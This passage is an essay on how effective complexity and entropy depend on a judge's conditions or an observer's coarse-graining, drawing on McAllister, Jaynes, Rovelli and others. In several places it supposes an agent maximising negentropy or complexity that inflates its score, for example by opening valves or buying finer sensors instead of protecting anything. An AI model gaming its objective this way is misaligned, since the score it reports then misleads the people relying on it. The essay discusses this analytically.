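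Ay and colleagues describe a judge's conditions as requirements on what the theory has to explain. In their example, a physicist wants a theory of the present state of the universe and thinks it important that the fine structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This physicist accepts only ensembles in which the expected value of the constant is close to 1/137. A colleague who regards the value as an accident also accepts other ensembles, so the first physicist will tend to find a larger effective complexity in the same universe.

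Conditions can also come from knowledge of how an object arose. Someone who measures the molecules of a gas usually also knows its temperature or total energy, and a good theory has to be consistent with that knowledge. In both cases the measurer specifies some observable quantities and an interval for each, and Ay and colleagues concede that the choice of intervals is somewhat arbitrary.

Adding conditions can only raise effective complexity or leave it unchanged, because the conditions remove candidates from the search for the smallest Y. If a judge insists on every detail, the only ensemble allowed is the one containing only that object, and effective complexity rises to about K. Random noise then ranks highest again. For ordinary objects, effective complexity can therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to almost K, depending on the judge.

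Let K(C) be the length of the shortest program that checks whether an object meets the judge's conditions. Ay and colleagues show that for incompressible strings, and for any string that isn't astronomically deep, adding the conditions raises effective complexity by at most about K(C), provided the conditions are well-behaved and the slack is large enough to also cover K(C). Since effective complexity without the conditions is only a few dozen bits, nearly all of an ordinary object's complexity comes from the judge's conditions.

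The judge's choice is less subjective than it sounds, because the judge only picks which of the object's bits to count and doesn't invent them. The number 1/137 in the physicist's condition, for example, comes from the universe. Still, a stricter judge will find more complexity in the same forest than a more lenient one, and a maximiser who read the totals without knowing the judges would think the forests themselves differed.

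Ay and colleagues set an object's effective complexity to infinity if no ensemble passes all three tests. An agent told to maximize effective complexity would therefore look for objects that the judge's conditions rule out. Restricting the goal to objects with a finite value avoids this.

### McAllister's objection

The philosopher James McAllister thinks effective complexity fails as a measure because it needs a judge. The effective complexity of a string is the algorithmic complexity, K, of its regular component, so someone has to split the string into a regular part and a random part to apply the measure. In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003), McAllister argues that a real data set allows many such splits.

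McAllister's example is a record of air temperature. It contains patterns on time scales from a single day to many millions of years, produced by different physical causes. Someone interested in the daily pattern treats all the others as noise, while someone who studies past climates treats the daily pattern as noise. Each split gives a regular component with its own K, and therefore its own effective complexity. The readings alone don't determine which pattern is the regular component. McAllister concludes that effective complexity depends on the "cognitive and practical interests" of the investigators.

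McAllister allows that one might instead look for a purely formal rule, one that makes no reference to anyone's interests. A rule that makes the regular part as simple as possible gives a value close to zero, because a trivial pattern will do and everything else can be treated as noise. A rule that allows no noise makes the whole string regular, so the value is K itself. Any rule in between has to specify how much noise to tolerate, and because nothing in the string determines that amount, the value is arbitrary. McAllister thinks a measure of information content should depend on the string alone, as K does and effective complexity does not.

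McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the most general form of the premise that data can be split in many ways. A pattern is any string that, added to a remainder, gives the data. The readings 12, 15, 13, 16 can be split into the pattern 12, 15, 12, 15 and the remainder 0, 0, 1, 1, or into the pattern 14, 14, 14, 14 and the remainder −2, 1, −1, 2. Any string of the right length can serve as the pattern, so there are infinitely many splits.

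He points out that scientists split the same data into pattern and noise in several ways. The sea's surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the planet's mass is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of currents, tides and similar causes. The simple pattern leaves large discrepancies, and the more complicated ones follow the measurements more closely.

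### Whether total information already answers him

McAllister's three outcomes leave out the rule that Gell-Mann and Lloyd use, which is to minimise the sum of Y and I. Adding a regularity increases Y, the length of the ensemble's description, and reduces I, the information still needed to specify the object. They keep the regularity if it reduces I by more bits than it adds to Y. The choice between simple patterns with much noise and complicated ones with little is therefore a trade-off between Y and I. One bit of Y counts the same as one bit of I because both are parts of a single description, whose length K measures.

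Suppose an invented record contains a million hourly temperatures, covering a little over a century. Each reading takes 8.7 bits to describe if no pattern is known. Knowing the daily cycle reduces this to 8.6 bits, knowing the annual cycle to 8.2, and knowing both to 8.0. Describing the ensemble itself takes 100 bits without either cycle, and each cycle adds another 100. The variation that remains after both cycles can't be compressed.

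| Regularities in the ensemble | Y | I | Y + I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8,700,000 | 8,700,100 |
| Daily cycle | 200 | 8,600,000 | 8,600,200 |
| Annual cycle | 200 | 8,200,000 | 8,200,200 |
| Both cycles | 300 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,300 |
| Every detail of this record | 8,000,300 | 0 | 8,000,300 |

The daily cycle alone fails this test because its total is about 600,000 bits above the minimum. The two patterns are superposed, and one ensemble can contain both, just as one theory of the sea's surface can cover both the Earth's rotation and its uneven mass. Only the last two rows reach the minimum, and the smaller Y of the two is 300. So a rule that refers to nobody's interests can pick out a pattern that is neither trivial nor the whole record. To this extent, McAllister's objection fails.

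However, the rule gives 300 bits out of eight million, very near the "close to zero" of his first outcome. The theorems about quick programs and stationary processes imply that we should expect this in general. The rule also still has a threshold. If the slack were 5% of K, or about 400,000 bits, only the annual cycle would qualify, not the daily one. At 10%, neither would.

Whether a weak pattern counts as a regularity can also depend on the length of the record. Suppose an eleven-year cycle takes 100 bits to describe and saves only 40 over this record. Including it brings the total to 60 bits above the minimum, so the search for the smallest Y leaves it out. In a record ten times as long, it would save 400 bits and be included. A cycle of many millions of years would make no visible difference to either record. A climatologist who knows about these cycles from other evidence can require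 their inclusion by imposing a condition, and so becomes a judge of what counts as a regularity.

McAllister would not accept the sum as a test of which patterns are real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed economy of description as one criterion for telling real patterns from spurious ones, but McAllister finds it insufficient. He argues that if any pattern in the data corresponds to a structure in the world, all of them do. Suñé and Martínez disagree, and they derive a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another.

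Effective complexity can be used without settling which patterns are real. Minimising the sum could identify the best ensemble for the whole record even if every one of McAllister's patterns were real. But someone who values real structure, and expects to find it by minimising the sum, needs Dennett or Suñé and Martínez to be right.

### Values relative to a context

Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, defend the measure while accepting McAllister's point that an object's relevant regularities are not unique. They hold that one could in principle find a unique value after appropriately defining the context of the investigation. The value then carries information about the context as well as the object, which they see as an advantage. They argue that philosophers can use the measure, but not K alone, to study how scientists choose between theories and how new properties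 emerge when the level of description changes.

The definition by Ay and colleagues supports the claim about uniqueness. Once the reference machine, δ, Δ and C are fixed, each string has exactly one effective complexity, even though no program can calculate it in general. The bound involving K(C) also supports the claim about context, perhaps more strongly than the defenders want, since for ordinary objects the number mostly reflects the conditions. The difficulty is the word "appropriately", because C has to be an exact set of ensembles, and we have no such set for a dry cleaner or a bird. Two people who tried to write down the cleaner's interests as a set C would probably produce different sets and so different numbers.

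McAllister's conclusion holds for the task he considers, measuring the information in a string. Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted to capture what people mean when they call something complex, and a measure of that kind should vary with people's interests because their use of the word does. Gross takes a similar view of biology. Biologists describe what the members of a class have in common, and they call an organism more complex than a random bag of cells because they treat the bag as one of countless bags with nothing interesting in common. Gross doubts that biologists need a concept of complexity that doesn't depend on such choices.

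Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists don't consider this a flaw. They can convert a speed from one frame to another if they know how the frames move. But no rule converts the designer's measure of a tie's complexity into the cleaner's, because the designer's description omits the stains. Even for speed, an instruction to go as fast as possible is incomplete until someone names a frame.

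## Entropy and the choice of coarse-graining

Someone who values order might aim for low entropy instead of effective complexity, to avoid relying on a judge. They would then maximise negentropy, the difference between the highest entropy a system could have and its actual entropy. But entropy also depends on the observer's choices, even though chemists measure it in the laboratory and engineers use it to design power stations. Physicists use several entropies, and each requires someone to choose a set of cells, an ensemble or both. A different choice can reverse which of two states counts as more ordered.

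### Three entropies and what each needs

A microstate of a gas consists of the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists treat it as one point in phase space, which has a dimension for each position and momentum coordinate of each molecule. Coarse-graining works as it did for the dice, but the classes are now regions of phase space, called cells. The Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of a cell's volume. For N molecules, the usual unit of volume is Planck's constant to the power 3N, which makes the volume a count of quantum states.

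Boltzmann's formula doesn't specify the cells. He grouped microstates that were macroscopically indistinguishable, but didn't define exactly what that meant. Xing (2017), in *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems*, quotes Einstein's complaint that "Neither Herr Boltzmann nor Herr Planck has given a definition of W", where W is the number of microstates in the cell.

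The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy as the average, over an ensemble, of minus the logarithm of the probability density. It is high when the probability is spread over a large part of phase space and low when concentrated in a small part. Physicists call this the fine-grained entropy because it uses the exact probabilities, without dividing phase space into cells.

The coarse-grained Gibbs entropy uses both ingredients. It evens out the probability within each cell and then applies Gibbs's formula. If pᵢ is the probability that the system is in cell i, and Vᵢ is the volume of that cell, the result is

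S = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/Vᵢ) = Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The term Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ is the average Boltzmann entropy of the cells, and the remaining term is the uncertainty about which cell the system is in. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the two terms observational entropy and treats Boltzmann entropy and fine-grained entropy as special cases. The sum equals the Boltzmann entropy when the cell is certain, and the fine-grained entropy when each cell contains a single microstate.

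| Entropy | What it measures | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Size of the cell that contains the actual microstate | The cells |
| Fine-grained Gibbs | Spread of the exact probabilities | The ensemble |
| Coarse-grained Gibbs | Spread after evening out each cell | The cells and the ensemble |

### Why the fine-grained entropy cannot be the goal

Fine-grained entropy does not require dividing phase space into cells, but it never changes in an isolated system. Each possible microstate carries its probability density along its path through phase space, and by Liouville's theorem, a region of phase space keeps its volume as it moves, even as its shape changes. McGlynn (2025) recalls in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics* that Gibbs compared this to stirring two liquids of different colours. One liquid winds through the other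 in ever finer threads, but each thread stays as strongly coloured as the original liquid.

A system with 16 microstates, arranged in a four-by-four grid, can illustrate how the choice of cells affects entropy. At each step, the law of motion swaps rows and columns, so a system in row 1, column 3 moves to row 3, column 1. The system starts in row 1, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the row's four states. One step later it is in column 1, again with a probability of 1/4 for each state. The fine-grained entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits before and after the step.

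An observer who can read only the row number uses the rows as cells. For this observer the entropy starts at 2 bits, because the system is certainly in row 1, which has four states. After the step every row is equally likely, so spreading each row's probability evenly over its four states gives every state a probability of 1/16, and the entropy is 4 bits. For an observer who can read only the column number, the same step of the same system lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 2.

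No action can change the fine-grained entropy of an isolated universe, so an agent that tried to keep it low would have no reason to choose one action over another. Fine-grained negentropy, the gap between the highest entropy a system could have and its fine-grained entropy, would be a worse goal. When a gas expands into an empty container, the highest entropy it could have rises while its fine-grained entropy stays the same, so its negentropy increases. The agent would therefore raise its score by opening valves, even though each time it would waste a chance to use the gas to drive a piston.

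Switching to another formula doesn't help. Barkan (2024), in *On the convergence of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium*, proves that the Rényi and Tsallis entropies are constant for the same reason. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar drawback. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that the initial state, the law of motion and t are enough to describe the state of a deterministic system after t steps. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so the complexity of the exact state can rise by only about 60 bits in 10^18 steps.

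The fine-grained entropy of part of an isolated system can change. Using Gibbs's analysis, McGlynn shows that a gas that has expanded into a vacuum gains entropy when it touches a large heat reservoir at the same temperature, while the combined entropy of the gas and reservoir stays constant. The gain appears because the separate entropies leave out the correlations between the two. An agent could therefore add up the entropies of separate parts, but it would have to choose the parts, just as Vidal and Delahaye's ethics requires a choice of components.

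Gibbs introduced coarse-graining to account for the increase in entropy that experiments show. Edwin Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, objected that this increase comes only from the averaging, and so depends on how someone drew the cells. In his alternative, the experimenter lists the measured quantities, such as energy and volume, and takes the highest Gibbs entropy of any ensemble that agrees with them. McGlynn wants teachers to adopt this approach and calls coarse-graining arbitrary in classical mechanics.

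This is a small improvement for a maximiser, since the list of measured quantities is also a free parameter. Barkan also shows that ordinary coarse-graining is a special case of the same procedure, in which the measured quantities are the probabilities of finding the system in each cell. Both approaches require someone to specify what the observer can tell apart.

### Ten coins

Two observers can rank the same two sequences of ten coins in opposite orders by entropy if they group sequences differently. For example, one might group them by the total number of heads, and the other by the number of heads in each half.

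| Sequence | Grouped by total heads | Grouped by heads in each half |
|---|---|---|
| HHHHHTTTTT | 252 sequences, 7.98 bits | 1 sequence, 0 bits |
| HHHHTTTTTT | 210 sequences, 7.71 bits | 5 sequences, 2.32 bits |

The sequence HHHHTTTTTT has lower Boltzmann entropy than HHHHHTTTTT if the observer counts total heads. It has higher entropy if the observer counts the heads in each half, because HHHHHTTTTT is the only sequence with five heads in the left half and none in the right.

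The effect is larger for negentropy. The largest cell holds 252 sequences when the observer counts total heads and 100 when the observer counts heads in each half, so the maximum entropies are 7.98 and 6.64 bits. HHHHHTTTTT therefore has zero negentropy for the first observer and 6.64 bits, the maximum, for the second.

The disagreement grows with the number of coins. Suppose a million coins lie in a row, with heads on the left half and tails on the right. Their entropy is about 999,990 bits if the observer records only the total number of heads, and zero if the observer records the number in each half. Unlike the change in K from switching reference machines, this difference has no fixed limit.

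The observer who counts each half knows more than the one who counts only the total, since adding the two halves gives the total. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2020), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, prove that splitting cells into smaller ones never raises the coarse-grained entropy, and the coins follow this rule. But observers with equally detailed information can disagree just as much about the entropy.

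Suppose a third observer counts the heads in the odd positions and in the even positions. This sorts the sequences into 36 cells of the same sizes as those of the observer who counts heads in each half. HHHHHTTTTT has three heads in the odd positions and two in the even ones, so it falls in a cell of 100 sequences and has an entropy of 6.64 bits. HTHTHTHTHT has an entropy of zero bits, because no other sequence has heads in all the odd positions and none in the even ones. For the observer who counts heads in each half, HHHHHTTTTT has zero bits and HTHTHTHTHT has 6.64.

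The information in a sequence also depends on the choice of ensemble, because it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the sequence's probability. If the coins are fair, every sequence of ten has a probability of 1/1,024, so ten heads and ten tails each carry 10 bits. If the coins land heads 90% of the time, ten heads have a probability of about 0.35 and carry 1.52 bits, while ten tails carry 33.2 bits. If they land tails 90% of the time, these last two figures swap.

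Gibbs's entropy is the average of these figures over all the sequences, which is 10 bits for the fair coins and 4.69 for the coins that favour heads. As with the horse race, the outcome alone doesn't show which ensemble to use. In Jaynes's method, the choice depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows nothing about the coins uses the fair ensemble, while someone who knows only that the average number of heads is nine uses the 90% ensemble, because it has the highest entropy of all the ensembles with that average.

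### Mixing two gases

The observer's choice of coarse-graining has more practical importance for gases than for coins, because with gases it determines how much work an engine can do.

Suppose a partition divides a box, with one mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. If they are different gases, the entropy rises by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. If both sides contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't change.

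Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the 11.5 J/K doesn't depend on which gases are in the box, as long as they differ. However similar the two gases are, they give the full amount, which drops to zero only if they are identical. Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox, and textbooks have long credited quantum theory with resolving it, because the theory treats particles of one kind as indistinguishable.

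Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had already explained the drop without quantum theory, by considering what it means to restore the original state. Undoing the mixing of two different gases takes work, because each kind of molecule has to be returned to its own side. If both sides held the same gas, putting the partition back is enough. The molecules don't have to return to where they were, because a thermodynamic state consists of a few measured quantities, which don't describe individual molecules.

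Jaynes then invents a case in which two observers disagree about the same box. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 can pass through an element called Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, chemists can't tell the two kinds apart. They assign no entropy change to mixing two samples of argon, and all their predictions come out right.

Once they have Whifnium, they can prepare pure A1 and pure A2 and put a Whifnium piston beside the partition. A2 passes through the piston but A1 doesn't, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box. If heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature at 300 K, one mole of A1 does about 1.7 kJ of work. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, yields the same amount from A2. The total is about 3.5 kJ, which is 300 K times 11.5 J/K and enough to lift a 70 kg person about five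 metres.

If the chemists instead remove the partition and let the two kinds mix without pistons, every atom could, by rare chance, follow the same path it might have followed before the discovery. Yet chemists now assign the process an entropy increase of 11.5 J/K, where earlier they would have assigned none. Jaynes concludes that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong, because they place it in different classes of microstates.

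The discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, was nearly a real case of this kind. Jaynes reports confusion in textbooks about whether to include the entropy of mixing isotopes.

An observer who knows about the pistons can also fool one who doesn't. The uninformed observer sees 3.5 kJ of heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work, while the argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy it started with. Entropy seems to have fallen by 11.5 J/K, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The informed observer knows that the argon's entropy rose by as much as the surroundings' fell. A third observer, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture, could fool them both. Jaynes thinks this series has no end, because a physical system always has more properties than anyone measures or controls.

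### What the second law requires

Jaynes's 1965 argument for the second law shows why entropy depends on control as well as knowledge. An experimenter prepares a system by setting a few quantities, such as temperature and volume. The system could then be in any microstate compatible with these settings, and together these microstates occupy a volume W₀ of phase space.

Motion preserves that volume. If the experiment ends in the same macrostate every time, that macrostate must be large enough to contain all the microstates that came from the starting ones. Its volume is therefore at least W₀, and the entropy, the logarithm of the volume, can't have gone down. This holds for any process that an experimenter can reliably repeat.

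The argument works for any list of quantities, as long as the experimenter uses the same list throughout. This explains why thermodynamics succeeded before anyone knew about isotopes. It also means that the success of the second law is no guide to which list to use.

In the same paper, Jaynes says that thermodynamics has no concept of the entropy of a physical system, only of a thermodynamic system, and that one physical system corresponds to many thermodynamic ones. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, for which the relevant quantities are temperature, pressure and volume in some experiments, and temperature, strain and electric polarisation in others. He says that asking for the entropy of the crystal has no meaning until someone specifies the quantities.

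### Whether this makes entropy subjective

Jaynes adopted the word "anthropomorphic" for this dependence. He describes a school of thought that militantly rejects it, on the grounds that tying entropy to information would make entropy subjective and cut it off from experimental facts. He answers that the number of fish a person can catch is an objective fact, although it depends on what that person knows about fish.

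The piston example supports his view. The 3.5 kJ is real work, and someone who only imagined owning a Whifnium piston would get none of it.

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) call the Boltzmann entropy an objective feature of a microstate that depends on a choice of coarse-graining. They point out that it doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, because it can be above zero even for an observer who knows the exact microstate. Jaynes denies that entropy is a property of the microstate at all. Much of this disagreement disappears once the coarse-graining is fixed, because both sides then agree on the entropy's value. They also agree that the microstate alone doesn't determine it.

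Xing, whose view is close to Jaynes's, says that choosing the macroscopic quantities amounts to drawing the border between microscopic and macroscopic by hand. Xing argues that creatures of our size have good reason to draw it roughly where we do, because we can't perceive molecular detail. That explains why people rarely disagree about the entropy of a steam engine, but it gives less guidance to an agent with far better instruments than ours.

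### Negentropy as a goal

The negentropy in the box of argon therefore depends on what someone can measure and control, and this can change what an agent would protect. Suppose an agent can prevent only one of two accidents. In the first, a mole of A1 mixes with a mole of A2. In the second, a mole of helium leaks from its half of a container into the empty half, which raises the helium's entropy by R log 2, or 5.8 J/K.

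An agent without the pistons counts no loss of negentropy from the argon accident, so it saves the helium. An agent with the pistons counts a loss of 11.5 J/K, so it saves the argon. Neither has made a mistake in its physics. An engineer would go by the equipment in the workshop, but an agent that thinks negentropy is good in itself, whoever uses it, has no particular set of equipment to go by.

The coarse-graining could be defined by what the agent can currently measure, but the agent could then easily improve its score by measuring more finely, because finer measurements never raise the entropy. If an agent that counted total heads started counting the heads in each half, the negentropy of HHHHHTTTTT would go from zero to its maximum although no coin had moved. Such an agent might spend its resources on sensors and do little to protect anything. Fixing the list of measurements in advance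 would prevent this, but the list would then need a justification.

Entropy is unusable as a goal if measurements are either too crude or perfectly exact. For an observer who puts all of phase space into one cell, every state has the highest possible entropy, so no state is better than any other. An observer who tracks every microstate exactly measures the fine-grained entropy, which can't rise in an isolated system, so nothing that happens to the system counts as a loss of order. Entropy changes only for observers between these extremes, and the size of the change depends on how finely they measure.

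A goal of low entropy has another gap that negentropy avoids. As Jaynes explains in *The Gibbs Paradox*, the traditional definition of entropy only compares states with the same number of molecules, so one could add any function of that number to the entropy without contradicting the definition. Evidence from chemical reactions and evaporation, where the number of molecules in a part of the system changes, can remove some of this freedom. Negentropy doesn't need this evidence, because it is the difference between the highest entropy and the actual one, so the added function cancels out.

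### Two hundred particles in a triangle

Barkan simulated observers with different measurements. Each of 200 separate systems has one particle bouncing around inside a triangular box. All the particles start in a small rectangle with the same energy, and each moves in a random direction. Numerical evidence suggests that triangles with suitable angles are strongly mixing, which means a particle's chance of being in a given region eventually depends only on the region's size, not on where the particle started.

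The observers know the energy and up to four averages over the 200 systems: the horizontal position, the vertical position and the square of each. For each set of averages, Barkan computed the most spread-out ensemble that agreed with them, as in Jaynes's method but restricted to states with the known energy. The observer who tracks only the average horizontal position assigns the highest entropy, and adding the other averages one by one lowers it.

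The four observers agree in the long run. As the particles spread over the triangle, all four entropies approach the same maximum, apart from small fluctuations because there are only 200 systems. Barkan proves that this must happen for any list of averages if the motion is strongly mixing and the ensemble is infinite. But the observers disagree about the earlier states, which still have some order, and a maximiser of negentropy would have to choose among states of that kind.

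Barkan also divided the triangle into nine cells and computed the ordinary coarse-grained entropy for the same particles. This entropy changes only when a particle crosses from one cell to another, so it moves in jumps, and at the start it doesn't change at all. Once all the particles are in one cell, squeezing them closer together has no effect on it, but for the observer who tracks all four averages, it lowers the entropy without limit. An agent minimizing the cell-based entropy would therefore stop when all the particles were in the smallest cell, while one minimizing the entropy based on the averages could keep squeezing them closer forever.

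### Cream and coffee

In the triangle, changing the measurements altered the size of the entropy but left its overall course much the same. In a simulation by Aaronson and colleagues, changing the coarse-graining determined whether one system ever became complex. They wanted to capture an intuition about a cup of coffee with cream on top. The entropy rises steadily as the two mix, but the cup looks most interesting halfway, when tendrils of cream run through the coffee.

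Their cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each step picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

To measure complexity, they replaced each cell's value with the average over a small square around it. They then rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed) and compressed the resulting picture with gzip, a file-compression program. They used the size of the compressed file to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the smoothed picture, which they call apparent complexity. They used the compressed size of the original grid to estimate the entropy.

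As expected, with three levels, complexity in both versions rose and then fell, with a peak roughly proportional to the width of the grid. But Aaronson and colleagues suspected that the rounding had created some of this complexity. When cream changes smoothly into coffee from top to bottom, some row lies on the border between two levels. Tiny random differences push its cells to one side or the other, and the resulting speckled row takes many bits to describe.

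They therefore used seven levels instead of three, and if a cell was within one level of the most common value in its row, they changed it to that value. For the interacting cup, the complexity still rose and fell, with somewhat more noise. For the non-interacting cup, the curve flattened at a low value. An agent that wanted complex cups would have reason to stop the non-interacting cup halfway through mixing if it measured complexity with three levels, but almost no reason if it used the adjusted seven.

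Aaronson and colleagues give a mathematical reason to trust the adjusted version in this case. They prove that if the squares are large enough, the smoothed picture of the non-interacting cup is very likely to be simple at any given time. The expected amount of cream depends only on the row and the time, so a short program can compute the picture from the width n of the grid and the number of steps t. The picture's complexity is therefore at most log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant. But with ten levels and a grid 100 cells wide, as in their pictures, each square would have to be much more than 54 cells wide, so the theorem concerns much larger cups.

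The adjustment also relies on knowing how the cup started. Comparing each cell with its row makes sense because the cream began as a horizontal layer. If the cream had started on the left, the speckle would run down the columns, and the same adjustment would miss much of it. For the interacting cup, Aaronson and colleagues have only numerical evidence. Compression gives only an upper limit on K, so they leave open whether the tendrils are complex or gzip just compresses them poorly.

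"The Coffee Automaton" (2014) acknowledges the worry that its smoothing might reveal more about human eyesight than about coffee. Sean Carroll, a physicist, and Scott Aaronson had discussed this problem in a blog exchange in 2011. Carroll called a coarse-graining fixed in advance "both legitimate and crucial", because our eyes can't register every molecule. Aaronson replied that he hadn't found a satisfactory way to formalise a macrostate. He had limited the computing time allowed for describing the cup instead, which avoids cells but requires someone to set the limit. The 2014 paper settled on smoothing over neighbouring cells, and defended this by arguing that physical interactions are themselves local.

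## Whether physics fixes the coarse-graining

Defending smoothing on the grounds that physical interactions are local is an attempt to base the choice of cells on physics rather than on anyone's instruments or interests. Others have made more ambitious attempts, basing the choice on the forces between systems, a system's own motion, or what a computer could do with the system. If one of these attempts fully succeeded, an agent that wanted low entropy would have a definite goal.

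### The variables that systems couple through

A cup of tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2015) concludes that macroscopic variables are the ones through which one system acts on another, and that they have nothing to do with knowledge. If a box of air touches the outside world only through a piston, its volume matters and its composition doesn't. With two pistons that have filters, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen, the amounts of the two gases also matter, and the air has a different entropy function.

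On this account, a system's entropy is physical, but relative to the other system it is coupled to. Rovelli shows how much this matters with a box of numbered balls that bounce around at random. He takes any ordinary stretch of their motion and paints yellow every ball in the right half at the start, and red every ball in the left half at the end (some balls get both colours). He then adds two light particles, one attracted only to the average position of the yellow balls and the other only to that of the red balls.

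Suppose there are 500 yellow balls and 500 red balls, and we record only whether each ball is on the left or the right. The particle coupled to the yellow balls treats all arrangements with the same number of yellow balls on the right as one macrostate. At the start, all the yellow balls are on the right and only the red balls are free to vary, so the entropy is 500 bits. By the end, the yellow balls have spread evenly and the entropy is about 995 bits. For the particle coupled to the red balls, entropy decreases during the same motion.

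| Particle coupled to | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow balls | 500 bits | 995 bits |
| Red balls | 995 bits | 500 bits |

Rovelli uses this to suggest that the low entropy of the early universe might reflect our own coupling to it, much as the daily rotation of the sky reflects the rotation of the Earth. The example is a problem for the goal of maximising negentropy, because an agent with the first particle's coupling would want to keep the box in its initial state, while one with the second's would want to bring about its final state. These preferences would not depend on either agent's opinion or ignorance.

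The philosopher David Albert objected that real interactions are less arbitrary than the forces in the example, because nature has only a few fundamental ones. Rovelli replies that these few interactions open innumerable channels. Light, for example, carries a practically infinite number of variables, and human eyes pick up three of them. He responds to the suggestion that our coarse-graining is simply the natural one by saying that "natural" too often means what we are used to.

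Matusch (2024), in *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past*, gives a better reason to doubt that couplings are this free. Suppose there are 100 boxes of gas on different planets, each with particles numbered from 1 to 10,000. Someone can pick a list of numbers that makes the gas in one box look ordered at the start, but the same list will almost certainly fail in the other 99 unless their initial states have something in common. We see a low-entropy past in every direction, however far we look. Matusch argues that the information in a coarse-graining that made a random universe look like this would have to grow with the universe's size.

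So an observer with simple couplings can't find order just anywhere, which removes the most extreme disagreements. But many simple couplings remain, as the two kinds of piston show. Rovelli's example of a suitable subsystem is the biosphere, for which the energy and frequency of light matter but the exact phase of a photon doesn't. The Earth radiates about as much energy as it receives, but at lower frequencies and so in more photons, which gives the outgoing light higher entropy. An agent could adopt the biosphere's couplings as its own standard. It could learn from physics what those couplings are, but not why the goal should refer to the biosphere.

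### Cells drawn by the motion

A system's own motion might determine its cells without reference to any second system. The textbook by Landau and Lifshitz contains the beginnings of this idea. In a mixture of reacting chemicals, the molecules' motions settle down long before the reactions finish, so the composition stays well defined while faster changes average out. In *Coarse grains*, Schulman and Gaveau turn this into a procedure that puts two microstates in the same cell if the system gets from one to the other quickly.

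They tested the procedure on a small model of a magnet, a ring of spins that each point up or down and flip at random. With six spins there are 64 microstates. A clustering program sorted these into 14 cells using only the distances that the motion defines. Magnetisation, the number of up spins minus the number of down spins, runs from −6 to 6. At the higher of two temperatures, no cell contained states whose magnetisation differed by more than 2, although the program made no reference to magnetisation. Physicists had long used magnetisation because it worked, and here the motion alone led to it.

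But the procedure needs a time scale. In another test, a particle hops at random around a ring of 50 sites. Over 10 steps it can't reach sites more than 10 places away, so distant sites never share a cell. Over 1,000 steps it is almost equally likely to be anywhere, and the procedure's distances between sites range only from 3.87 to 3.96, so a program might well put the whole ring in one cell. Schulman and Gaveau state that they have no unique prescription and that the cells, and therefore the entropy, depend on a characteristic time of observation.

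A tiny magnet might flip between its two polarities about once a day. For an agent that works in seconds, the polarity is a macroscopic variable and can store a bit, but for one that works in centuries, both polarities belong to the same cell, so the magnet can't store a bit. Schulman and Gaveau also ask what their method implies for carbon-12 and carbon-14, which one observer can separate and another can't. They answer that the motion has to include the observer, because whoever separates the isotopes does so through physical interactions, like the couplings Rovelli describes.

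A stricter requirement is that the partition of phase space be memoryless, or Markovian, meaning that once the present cell is known, earlier cells don't help predict future ones. This holds if the probability of each future cell, given the whole history of cells, equals the probability found by spreading probability evenly over the present cell and running the motion forward.

The four-by-four grid, in which each step swaps a state's row and column, fails this test when the cells are rows. If probability is spread evenly over row 3, one step gives each row a chance of 1/4. But an observer who saw the system in row 1 and then in row 3 knows that it is in column 1 and will move to row 1 next. Because of this failure, the entropy of a system that starts in row 1 goes from 2 bits to 4 and back to 2, so the second law doesn't hold for these cells.

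A deterministic and reversible system can still have memoryless cells. Suppose a particle sits on a ring beside an endless row of digits set in advance by coin tosses. At every step it moves right if the next digit is 1 and left if it is 0, and the row shifts by one place. Someone who sees only the particle's position sees a random walk, and knowing its earlier positions doesn't help them predict the next move. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use more elaborate systems of this sort to show that irreversible behaviour is compatible with reversible laws. Much of modern thermodynamics assumes that realistic systems have approximately memoryless cells, but Ebtekar and Hutter say that nobody has yet worked out when this is true.

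Solving that problem would not settle the choice, because the memoryless condition can rule out some partitions, such as the rows, and still leave more than one that satisfies it. In the grid, a partition with a single cell and a partition with one cell per state are both memoryless, and entropy is useless as a goal at both of these extremes. On the ring, the particle's position is memoryless both alone and together with the next digit.

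### An entropy for a single state

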